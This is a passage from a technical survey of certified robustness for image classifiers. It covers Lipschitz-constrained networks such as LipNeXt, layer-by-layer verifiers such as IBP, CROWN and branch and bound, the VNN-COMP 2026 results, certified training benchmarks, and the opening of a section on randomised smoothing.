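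Suppose h is L-Lipschitz in ℓ2 and predicts class A at x with margin M. A shift δ changes the score of A by a and the score of some rival B by b, so A's lead over B changes by a − b. Hölder's inequality with p = 2 gives |a − b| ≤ √2 × √(a² + b²). The second factor cannot exceed the length of the whole vector of score changes, which is at most L‖δ‖. The lead starts at M or more and falls by at most √2 × L‖δ‖, so A stays ahead of every rival whenever

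‖δ‖ < M / (√2 × L)

The factor √2 allows for the worst case, in which A's score falls and B's rises by the same amount. If L refers to another norm, Brau and colleagues give the factor as 2 raised to the power 1/q. It equals 2 for ℓ∞, because each score can change by L‖δ‖, and 1 for ℓ1, because the two changes can total at most L‖δ‖.

If L is known, one run of the network gives both the prediction and its radius. Certificates from random noise, the main alternative, need thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, according to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026).

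A margin alone does not show how robust a network is. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that dividing all the scores by 10 divides both the margin M and the Lipschitz constant L by 10, so the radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues compare two networks at one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but an ℓ2 shift of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. The network with a controlled Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of about 0.24.

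Unlike the linear radius, this one is only a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. It equals the distance only if A's lead over its nearest rival falls at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. A separate constant for each pair of classes can tighten the bound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses such constants, which limit how fast one class's lead over another can change. If the last layer gives two classes similar weight vectors, their scores tend to rise and fall together, and the constant for that pair can be far below √2 × L.

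The same reasoning works for models that label every pixel of an image, such as those that detect roads and pedestrians for a car. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) compute a radius for each pixel, then bound how many pixels one attack can flip. An ℓ2 shift of size ε can change the full set of scores by at most Lε, and the attacker has to divide that change among the pixels. The squared radii of the flipped pixels can therefore sum to at most ε². If every pixel has a radius of 0.1 and ε is 0.5, the attacker can flip at most 25 pixels, even though no single pixel is certified at 0.5. Massena and colleagues certify a 1,024 × 1,024 image in under 0.1 seconds and report that their method runs about 600 times faster than smoothing with comparable certificates.

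### Why multiplying the layers' constants is usually loose

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, but for a chain of layers, the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound that is easy to compute. In the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix stretches any vector. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1.

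The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the pair has a constant of 1. But each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. Ten such pairs still have a constant of 1, while the product is 4¹⁰, which makes the certified radius more than a million times too small. Trained networks are less extreme, but the product is too large for the same reason. Multiplying the constants assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most.

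Residual networks add each block's input to the output of its branch, which can also make the Lipschitz bound looser. If the branch has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the simple bound for the block is 1 + 1 = 2, so the bound for the network doubles with every block. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) addresses this with LiResNet, whose blocks have a linear branch. Adding the input to the output of a linear branch is equivalent to applying a single matrix, whose spectral norm can be much smaller than the sum of the two parts' norms.

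One can also bound several layers together instead of multiplying their separate constants. In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) describe each activation by the range of its slope (0 to 1 for ReLU) and combine these ranges with the weights in one large matrix inequality. Weights that satisfy the inequality give a residual network with the chosen Lipschitz constant. On 121 small tabular data sets, they report accuracy 3 to 13% higher than with SLL layers, an earlier design based on a similar inequality for a single inner layer.

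Most designers avoid the slack by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Any number of these layers in a row therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The activations should preserve length too. ReLU does not, because it discards negative values, so many of these networks use the absolute value or MinMax, which sorts pairs of values.

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant restricts which functions it can represent, but the restriction may be mild. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that suitably constrained networks with sorting activations can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output. It is an open question whether the same holds for functions with several outputs, such as the scores of a multi-class classifier.

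### Three ways to enforce the constraint

The oldest of the three methods adds a penalty to the training loss. Brau and colleagues trace it to Cisse and colleagues' 2017 Parseval networks, where the penalty grows with the squared difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. That difference is zero exactly when the columns of W have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Training minimizes the penalty and the classification loss together, so the final matrices are only close to orthogonal. A sound certificate has to use their measured norms instead of assuming that they equal 1.

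With reparameterisation, the optimiser adjusts an unconstrained matrix V, and the network uses a function of V that is always orthogonal, so the constraint cannot be violated. One such function is the matrix exponential of V − Vᵀ. For a 2 × 2 layer, V − Vᵀ contains only one free number, and its exponential is a rotation with that number as its angle, so the layer remains a rotation for any V. Other methods use functions that take less computation. Training has to evaluate the function, and differentiate through it, for every layer at every step. For ordinary dense layers, the finished matrix can be stored, and prediction then takes no more computation than usual. Convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image, are harder to handle, and several methods need a Fourier transform for them even at prediction time.

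The third route changes the optimiser so that it starts from an orthogonal matrix and stays within the set of orthogonal matrices, a smooth curved surface called a manifold. An ordinary gradient step would leave this surface, so the optimiser discards the part of the gradient that points away from it and multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation. For a 2 × 2 matrix, this changes the angle. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet found a way to do this directly for convolution filters, so a network trained like this needs another way to combine neighbouring pixels.

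Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) collect many of these layers in one software library, *Orthogonium*. Their tests revealed critical errors in existing implementations, which is worrying because the guarantee depends on the layer computing exactly what its formula specifies.

### Losses that enlarge the margin

A network with L = 1 can still have tiny margins, in which case its certificates are correct but cover radii too small to be useful. Since an input is certified at radius ε when its margin exceeds √2 × Lε, one can train for larger margins directly with the hinge loss max(0, √2 × Lε − M). Here M is the true class's score minus the highest other score, which is negative when the prediction is wrong.

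A smoother version subtracts an offset, typically √2 × Lε, from the true class's score before computing the cross-entropy. The loss is then low only when the true class's score exceeds every other score by more than the offset. This version also divides the scores by a number called the temperature. Brau and colleagues report that a higher temperature raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

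GloRo, a method from 2021, adds an artificial class whose score is that of the runner-up plus √2 × Lε. An input is certified exactly when the artificial class scores below the top original class, so ordinary training on the enlarged set of classes also trains for certification. EMMA, the loss introduced with LiResNet, accounts for several rival classes at once and adjusts the offset to those that are close. The loss of a later network, BRONet, reduces the reward for enlarging margins that already comfortably exceed the target, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for the other examples.

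The choice of L affects training, even though rescaling the scores afterwards does not change the radius. Cross-entropy rewards large differences between scores. With a low L, the network can produce them only by keeping inputs far from the boundary, which may reduce accuracy. Chiron and colleagues choose L by calibration, meaning that the network's confidence should match how often it is right. After each pass through the training data, they check the confidence on held-out examples, then lower L if the network is overconfident and raise it if it is underconfident. In one of their experiments, the best-calibrated network had L ≈ 32, whereas the usual value is 1. This method replaces a search by hand, but a well-calibrated network is not necessarily robust at the radius an application requires. The user still has to set the offset to get more robustness or more accuracy.

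### Why standard attention has no global constant

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, process sequences of tokens, such as pieces of text or image patches. Their central operation, attention, replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products between tokens, so the input determines both the weights and the values being averaged.

For example, suppose the three tokens are the single numbers 0, s and −s, and all the learned parameters are 1. The first token's product with each of the three is 0, so the weights are equal and its new value is 0. If the first token changes from 0 to a small number t, the weights shift towards s and away from −s, and the new value is approximately t × (2s² + 1)/3. The change in the first token is multiplied by 1 when s = 1, by 67 when s = 10 and by 6,667 when s = 100. Since s can be arbitrarily large,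 no single L works for all inputs.

The failure can occur with only three tokens, so the unlimited length of the sequence cannot be the whole explanation, although one passage of the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) attributes the failure to it. Limiting the size of the tokens would make the Lipschitz constant finite, but the constant grows with the square of that limit, and a deep network applies attention many times.

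One Lipschitz version of attention replaces dot products with negative squared distances, which gives a Lipschitz bound that does not depend on token magnitude but still grows with sequence length. LipsFormer, a transformer that uses scaled cosine similarity, also replaces the usual normalisation layers, which can stretch inputs without limit when the values in a token are nearly equal. These designs have mainly helped to stabilise training. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

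### LipNeXt and its predecessors

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, uses neither attention nor convolutions. It represents an image as a grid of positions, each with a list of numbers called channels. Each block of the network first adds a learned value to every position to encode its location in the image. It then multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them one position up, down, left or right, and reverses the multiplication. Values that leave the grid reappear on the opposite side, so the shift only rearranges numbers and preserves distances. A second orthogonal matrix mixes the channels again, and the block takes the absolute value of three quarters of them. Just before classification, the network computes the ℓ2 norm of each channel across the image. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs.

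Hu and colleagues justify the movement with a theorem that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter merely moves the image. The theorem requires the image to be large enough compared with the filter, a condition they do not state. For example, on a 3 × 3 image with wrap-around edges, a 3 × 3 filter with one entry of 7/9 and eight of −2/9 also preserves distances. The result holds for a k × k filter if the image is at least 2k − 1 positions wide and high, so the argument for the design still applies to small filters on ordinary images.

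The optimiser follows the third route above. The exact rotation at each step requires a matrix exponential, which is slow to compute, but the steps in large networks are small enough that a few terms of its power series suffice. The approximation errors accumulate, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data. These shortcuts allowed Hu and colleagues to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters, while most earlier systems had at most 32 million.

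The table shows results on CIFAR-10 as Hu and colleagues report them. The radii are in ℓ2, and all accuracies are percentages.

| Network | Generated training images | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | no | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL (2022) | no | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
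| LiResNet | no | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | no | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, small | no | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, medium | no | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | yes | 68 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, large | yes | 512 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The small LipNeXt and BRONet are similar in size, so comparing them is the fairest test of the design. LipNeXt scores 3.4 points higher at the largest radius but no higher on unaltered images. Without extra data, a larger LipNeXt does better on unaltered images but worse at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small data set. AOL, whose layers are only approximately orthogonal, still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among the networks trained without generated images, but it gives up much of its accuracy on unaltered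 images.

Training on images produced by a generative model helps every design. With them, the largest LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of unaltered images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii. It has more than seven times as many parameters as BRONet and leads it by 5.5 points on unaltered images, but by only 1.3 points at 108/255. Adding data may help more than adding parameters, at least for a while. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

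These radii are small. With 3,072 features, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 108/255 implies an ℓ∞ certificate of only about 2/255. For larger ℓ∞ radii, it is better to control the Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞ directly. The L-infinity distance nets with the close bounds on MNIST do this.

ImageNet, with photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder. At ε = 1, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 22.4% and classifies 41.0% of unaltered images correctly. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for the radius of 36/255. Its certified accuracy at that radius is 41.2%, and it classifies 57.0% of unaltered images correctly. No single network has both 57.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 22.4% certified accuracy at ε = 1, so a user has to decide before training which radius matters.

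The improvement at ε = 1 is large, since LiResNet certified only 14.2% there. At ε = 36/255, Hu and colleagues claim a gain of 3% over earlier work, but this holds only against networks trained without generated images. BRONet, trained with generated images, had already reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters, half a percentage point less than LipNeXt with 2 billion. LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, so it might improve with them. In tests on 400 of the classes, wider networks kept improving, but doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not raise certified accuracy.

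LipNeXt has not replaced smoothing as a leading method for ℓ2 perturbations. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) still lists smoothing and Lipschitz networks together as the leading methods.

### When the certificate is right on paper and wrong on the computer

The certificate divides by L, so an underestimate of L overstates the radius. Power iteration, the most common way to compute a spectral norm, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and approaches the norm from below, so stopping early can make the certificate false. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, so stopping early only makes the radius smaller. They also describe flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in the original GloRo software. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of the MNIST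 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than it had left uncertified.

The proofs apply to exact real numbers, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. Murray took a certifier whose own calculations are exact and tested it on networks that use ordinary 32-bit numbers. He found pairs of inputs that a network classified differently even though the certifier had certified one as stable within a radius that included the other. For normally trained networks, these failures occurred only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, his search found no false certificate for any test image.

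An attacker who controls the weights can do much more. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and changed the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, so the margins and the Lipschitz constant stay practically the same. But a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits, so the rounding errors on the inflated values are large compared with the real scores. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same manipulation of a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

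This attacker is stronger than the usual one, who can change only the input, but the threat is realistic for anyone who downloads a network from a stranger and certifies it before use. Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the ball and requires the margin to exceed √2 × Lε, or the tighter limit for the pair of classes, by that amount. Using a larger L instead would not help, because rounding can change the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. His certifier rejects all the false certificates he found. On normally trained networks it rejects few correct ones, except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovers most of them.

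## Certificates from bounds computed layer by layer

A Lipschitz constant must hold across the whole input space, so the steepest region of a network limits the certificate even for inputs far from it. Other methods start from the ball around one input and compute, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron can take for inputs in that ball. These methods work on ordinary networks, but must repeat the calculation for every input.

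### Passing a box through the network

The simplest version is interval bound propagation (IBP). An ℓ∞ ball is a box with centre c = x and half-width r = ε for every feature. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b turns this box into one with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Each entry of |W|r is the worst-case change already derived for a linear score with separate feature limits. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the ends of the new interval.

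Repeating these two steps gives a range for every score. To certify a prediction, one makes the last layer compute the predicted class's score minus each other class's score, and checks that the lower bound on every difference is positive. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

Take a network with two features whose prediction depends on the sign of one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1.5

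At x = (1, 0) the output is 1.5. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ then lie in [0, 2], and ReLU leaves these intervals unchanged. The difference between two numbers in [0, 2] can be anything from −2 to 2. The interval for f is therefore [−0.5, 3.5], which gives no certificate because it includes negative values.

An output of −0.5 would require x₁ = 0.5 at the first ReLU and x₁ = 1.5 at the second at the same time. Intervals allow this because they don't record that the two neurons share their inputs. Keeping track of the inputs avoids the problem. Neither ReLU receives a negative number anywhere in the box, so both leave their input unchanged, and f = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 1.5 = 1.5 + 2x₂. This lies in [0.5, 2.5], which certifies the positive sign.

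### Linear bounds for undecided ReLUs

The exact formula was available only because neither ReLU's input could change sign. At a radius of 0.6, both inputs range from −0.2 to 2.2, so each ReLU may be on or off. Linear relaxation encloses such an undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If its input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

a × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l), for any slope a from 0 to 1

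The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin.

CROWN (2018) applies these lines backwards from the output. To find a lower bound on f, it replaces each ReLU with a positive coefficient by its lower line and each one with a negative coefficient by its upper line. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only a linear function of the features remains. The dual-norm formula for linear models gives the minimum of that function over the ball, so the method also works for ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls.

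In the example, the backward pass gives

f ≥ a(x₁ + x₂) − (11/12)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.2) + 1.5

With a = 0, the minimum of the right-hand side is −0.7, no better than the interval bound. With a = 1, the minimum is 0.2, and the best slope, a = 11/12, raises it to about 0.217. A successor, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the certificate holds even if the search stops early.

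| ℓ∞ radius | Lower bound from intervals | Lower bound from the best lines | True minimum of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.217 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | −0.9 | −0.043 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | −1.1 | −0.288 | −0.1 |

Interval bounds certify this input at radii below 0.375, and linear bounds certify it at radii up to about 0.68. The prediction is actually stable up to 0.75.

### Closing the gap by splitting into cases

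At a radius of 0.7, linear bounds fail to prove stability, although no allowed shift changes the sign of f. Branch and bound can prove it by choosing an undecided ReLU and treating its two states as separate cases. Suppose we split on the second ReLU. If x₁ − x₂ is positive or zero, that ReLU equals x₁ − x₂. The first ReLU is always at least x₁ + x₂, so f ≥ 1.5 + 2x₂ ≥ 0.1. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, the second ReLU is zero and f is at least 1.5. Since f is positive in both cases, stability is proved.

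Splitting on the first ReLU instead would leave a case with a bound of −0.043, so the verifier would have to split again. At a radius of 0.8, no amount of splitting can produce a proof, because f = −0.1 at the allowed input (1, −0.8).

A later method, β-CROWN, also uses the condition that defines each case. Where a ReLU's input z is known to be at most zero, adding μz to the function being bounded, for any μ ≥ 0, can only lower it, so a lower bound on the sum is also valid for the original function. The method searches for the μ that gives the highest bound. (The β in its name has nothing to do with the failure probability β of a statistical guarantee.)

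A verifier is sound if every proof it reports is correct. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Intervals and CROWN are sound but incomplete, since they can end with the answer "unknown". Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks because, once the state of every ReLU is fixed, each remaining case is a linear problem that can be solved exactly. Even a complete verifier may give no answer within a time limit.

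### Why exact verification is hard

A network with m undecided ReLUs can have up to 2^m cases. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. A fast method for all such questions would therefore also give fast methods for every other NP-complete problem, and no fast method is known for any of them.

One of these problems, 3-SAT, shows why. It is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "A is true" or "B is false". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that encodes 3-SAT problems as networks, using building blocks inspired by those of Katz and colleagues.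 Each variable becomes a feature between 0 (false) and 1 (true). If the values of a clause's three conditions add up to s, then 1 − ReLU(1 − s) reaches 1 only when s is at least 1. For each feature x, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1. An input that makes the first expression 1 for every clause and the second 0 for every feature is a solution to the 3-SAT problem, so a verifier that rules out such inputs has proved that no solution exists.

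This is a worst-case result. A real network may have few undecided ReLUs in a small ball, in which case the search can finish quickly.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The annual competition gives every tool hardware of equal cost and a time limit for each question. Its oldest benchmark consists of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with 300 neurons and five input features. The first attempts to verify properties of these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

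The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately minimal entry called SuperSimple ran an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, but did not use branch and bound. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs.

This comparison exaggerates the value of splitting, because the designers of some benchmarks had removed the images that CROWN alone could certify. One of these benchmarks uses residual networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that classify small photographs into 100 classes. With a limit of 100 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of its 200 properties and SuperSimple proved none. On a malware benchmark that wasn't filtered this way, α,β-CROWN proved 121 properties and SuperSimple proved 120.

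The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But some of those properties let the attacker change only a single pixel, which leaves few ReLUs undecided. Two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each were much harder. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties.

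Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but some of these proofs may be false. The designers had removed the images for which their attack found adversarial examples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. Elsewhere in the competition, the organisers marked ten of ACT's results as incorrect. A tool loses 150 points for an incorrect result and earns 10 for a correct one, but when the answer isn't known in advance, the organisers can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

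The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions with no result marked incorrect, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require tools to output their proofs. A separate program could then check each proof, and users would no longer have to trust the verifier's code.

### Training networks that are easy to certify

Training a network only against attacks doesn't make it easy to certify. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained CNN7, a standard seven-layer network, this way on CIFAR-10 for *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods. A branch-and-bound verifier given 1,000 seconds per image then failed to certify any of the first ten test images.

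Certified training minimizes a loss computed from these bounds. For each training example, it computes a lower bound on the margin by which the true class's logit exceeds each other class's logit, then evaluates the cross-entropy with every margin set to its lower bound. The result is an upper bound on the robust loss.

IBP training uses intervals to compute the leads. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal and colleagues had to raise ε gradually from zero to keep training stable, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the certified one. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers but a backward CROWN pass for the final scores, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

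Three newer methods train on a loss that is not a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. All use projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction of higher loss and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. SABR runs this attack, then applies intervals to a small box around the point it finds. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and the attack for the rest, so that the first part's overestimate and the second part's underestimate partly cancel. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss. The certificates are still valid because they come from a sound verifier that is run after training and does not use the training loss.

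### Why loose bounds can train better networks

Mao and colleagues report that training with tighter relaxations often gives worse results, and that intervals, the loosest relaxation, remain the most effective. They cite work that attributes this to the loss, which can be jagged, discontinuous or overly sensitive to the weights when the bounds are tight.

CROWN's usual rule for the lower line can make the bound jump. It sets the slope to 1 if u is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. If z lies in [−1, 1.01], the line falls to −1, but if z lies in [−1.01, 1], it stays at 0. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the bound by a whole unit, and the gradient doesn't indicate that the jump is near. The ends of an interval, by contrast, always move continuously with the weights.

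Another reason is that the looseness of intervals depends on the network, and training can change the network. Within the box of radius 0.5, the earlier example has exactly the same outputs as

g(x) = 2 × ReLU(x₂ + 0.75)

For g, interval propagation gives the exact range, [0.5, 2.5]. Both networks are equally robust in this box, but only g has a low IBP loss, because f relies on two large terms that cancel. Training with interval bounds favours networks like g, for which those bounds are nearly tight. Training with tighter bounds penalises such cancellation less, so the trained network may be harder to certify.

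This pressure also rules out networks that would have been more accurate, and it grows with the radius. With ordinary training, CNN7 classifies 91.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. In tests by Mao and colleagues, IBP training reduced this to 67.5% at a radius of 2/255 and 48.5% at 8/255, while MTL-IBP reduced it to 78.8% and 54.3%. The loss on MNIST is much smaller. At a radius of 0.3, all the certified training methods kept about 98.5% accuracy or more, compared with 99.5% for ordinary training.

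### Comparing whole trade-offs instead of single networks

Every certified training method has settings that trade accuracy on unaltered inputs (clean accuracy) for certified accuracy. Authors usually publish one network per method and radius, so a method can look better only because its authors chose a different compromise or tuned it more. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared Pareto fronts instead. A network is on the Pareto front if every other network found that beats it on one measure does worse on the other.

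An automatic search ran three times for each method and radius, trying 100 settings per run. It estimated certified accuracy with incomplete verifiers that need little compute. α,β-CROWN then checked the best networks, taking up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table compares results from CTBENCH with networks chosen from the new fronts. All the networks use CNN7, and each pair gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

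| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Method | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| | SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
| | SABR | 52.7 / 35.3 | 56.1 / 34.3 |
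| | MTL-IBP | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| | SABR | 30.6 / 21.0 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| | MTL-IBP | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

Methods that earlier comparisons had tuned poorly gained the most. CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and SABR gained more than eleven on Tiny ImageNet. At the two smaller radii, SABR tends to give the best clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and the certified accuracies in the table differ by barely a point, so progress at this radius since 2018 has been slight.

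Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Kaulen and colleagues trained each setting once during the search and treat differences of up to 0.5 points as insignificant, a range that includes the 0.1-point gain in certified accuracy for MTL-IBP at 2/255.

A more serious problem is that they chose the settings on the test images, following a common practice that they call "clearly problematic". When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, the new fronts were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that published results overstate how well these methods work on new images. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop, but accuracy on new images is probably lower than the table shows, so its figures are best used to compare methods.

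Verification is also slow, taking 1,585 hours in total for the SABR networks at 2/255. Reducing the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours and left the front unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of allowing ever longer runs.

Verifiers can leave many images undecided even with long time limits. Ladner and colleagues report on a wider CNN7 with 85.4% clean accuracy and 60.3% certified accuracy at 2/255. The verifier timed out on another 14.3% of the test images, so the network's robust accuracy on this test set could be as high as 74.6%.

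LipNeXt avoids this search, but it certifies far fewer images for small ℓ∞ balls. At an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which covers an ℓ∞ radius of about 2/255, the small version trained without generated images certifies 45.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The SABR network in the table certifies 64.4% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, with slightly lower clean accuracy. However, its certificates do not cover the larger changes to a few pixels that an ℓ2 ball allows.

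## Certificates from random noise and a majority vote

Randomised smoothing only requires running a model many times, so it works with models of any size or design. Lipschitz certificates need specially designed layers, and verifiers that work layer by layer are often slow or inconclusive on large networks. However, the proof from randomised smoothing applies to a new classifier built from the model, and it has a small probability of being wrong.

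### The smoothed classifier

Smoothing starts from any classifier h, called the base classifier, and a noise level σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that h predicts most often when random noise is added to the input:

g(x) = the class c for which the probability that h(x + ν) = c is highest

The Gaussian noise ν adds to each feature an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Although g is defined using noise, it always gives the same class for the same x. Computing g exactly would require running h on infinitely many noisy copies of x, so a program has to estimate it from a finite number of votes.

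The cloud of noisy copies around x overlaps heavily with the cloud around a nearby x + δ, so if h assigns 90% of the copies around x to class A, it must also assign most of the copies around x + δ to A. Lecuyer and colleagues turned this idea into a proof and trained the first certifiable classifier for ImageNet, but the radii they certified were smaller than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the largest ℓ2 radius that can be proved from the votes alone.

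### The worst base classifier is a half-space

Suppose h returns A for noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is above one half. After a shift δ, g still predicts A if h returns A for more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. The proof uses no other assumption about h, so it must hold even for the base classifier that returns A with probability at least p around x but as rarely as possible around x + δ.

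That classifier must assign A to a region with probability p under the noise around x, and the region should have as little probability as possible under the noise around x + δ. At any point z, the ratio of the two densities is

density around x + δ / density around x = exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ²)

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and rises with that distance. The worst region for A therefore contains the points with the lowest ratios, which are all the points on one side of a plane perpendicular to δ. For any other region with the same probability around x, swapping some of its points for points with lower ratios would reduce its probability around x + δ. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

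Only the noise along δ now matters, and it is normal with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The half-space with probability p around x ends at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Its edge is closer to x + δ by ‖δ‖, so its probability there is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This exceeds one half exactly when

‖δ‖ < R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

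With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and p = 0.99 gives 1.16.

This formula allows for the possibility that all the remaining votes go to a single rival. If the runner-up has probability at most q, the radius is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the radius is 0.55σ instead of 0.25σ. Cohen and colleagues use the simpler formula because they found that most of the remaining votes usually go to one rival.

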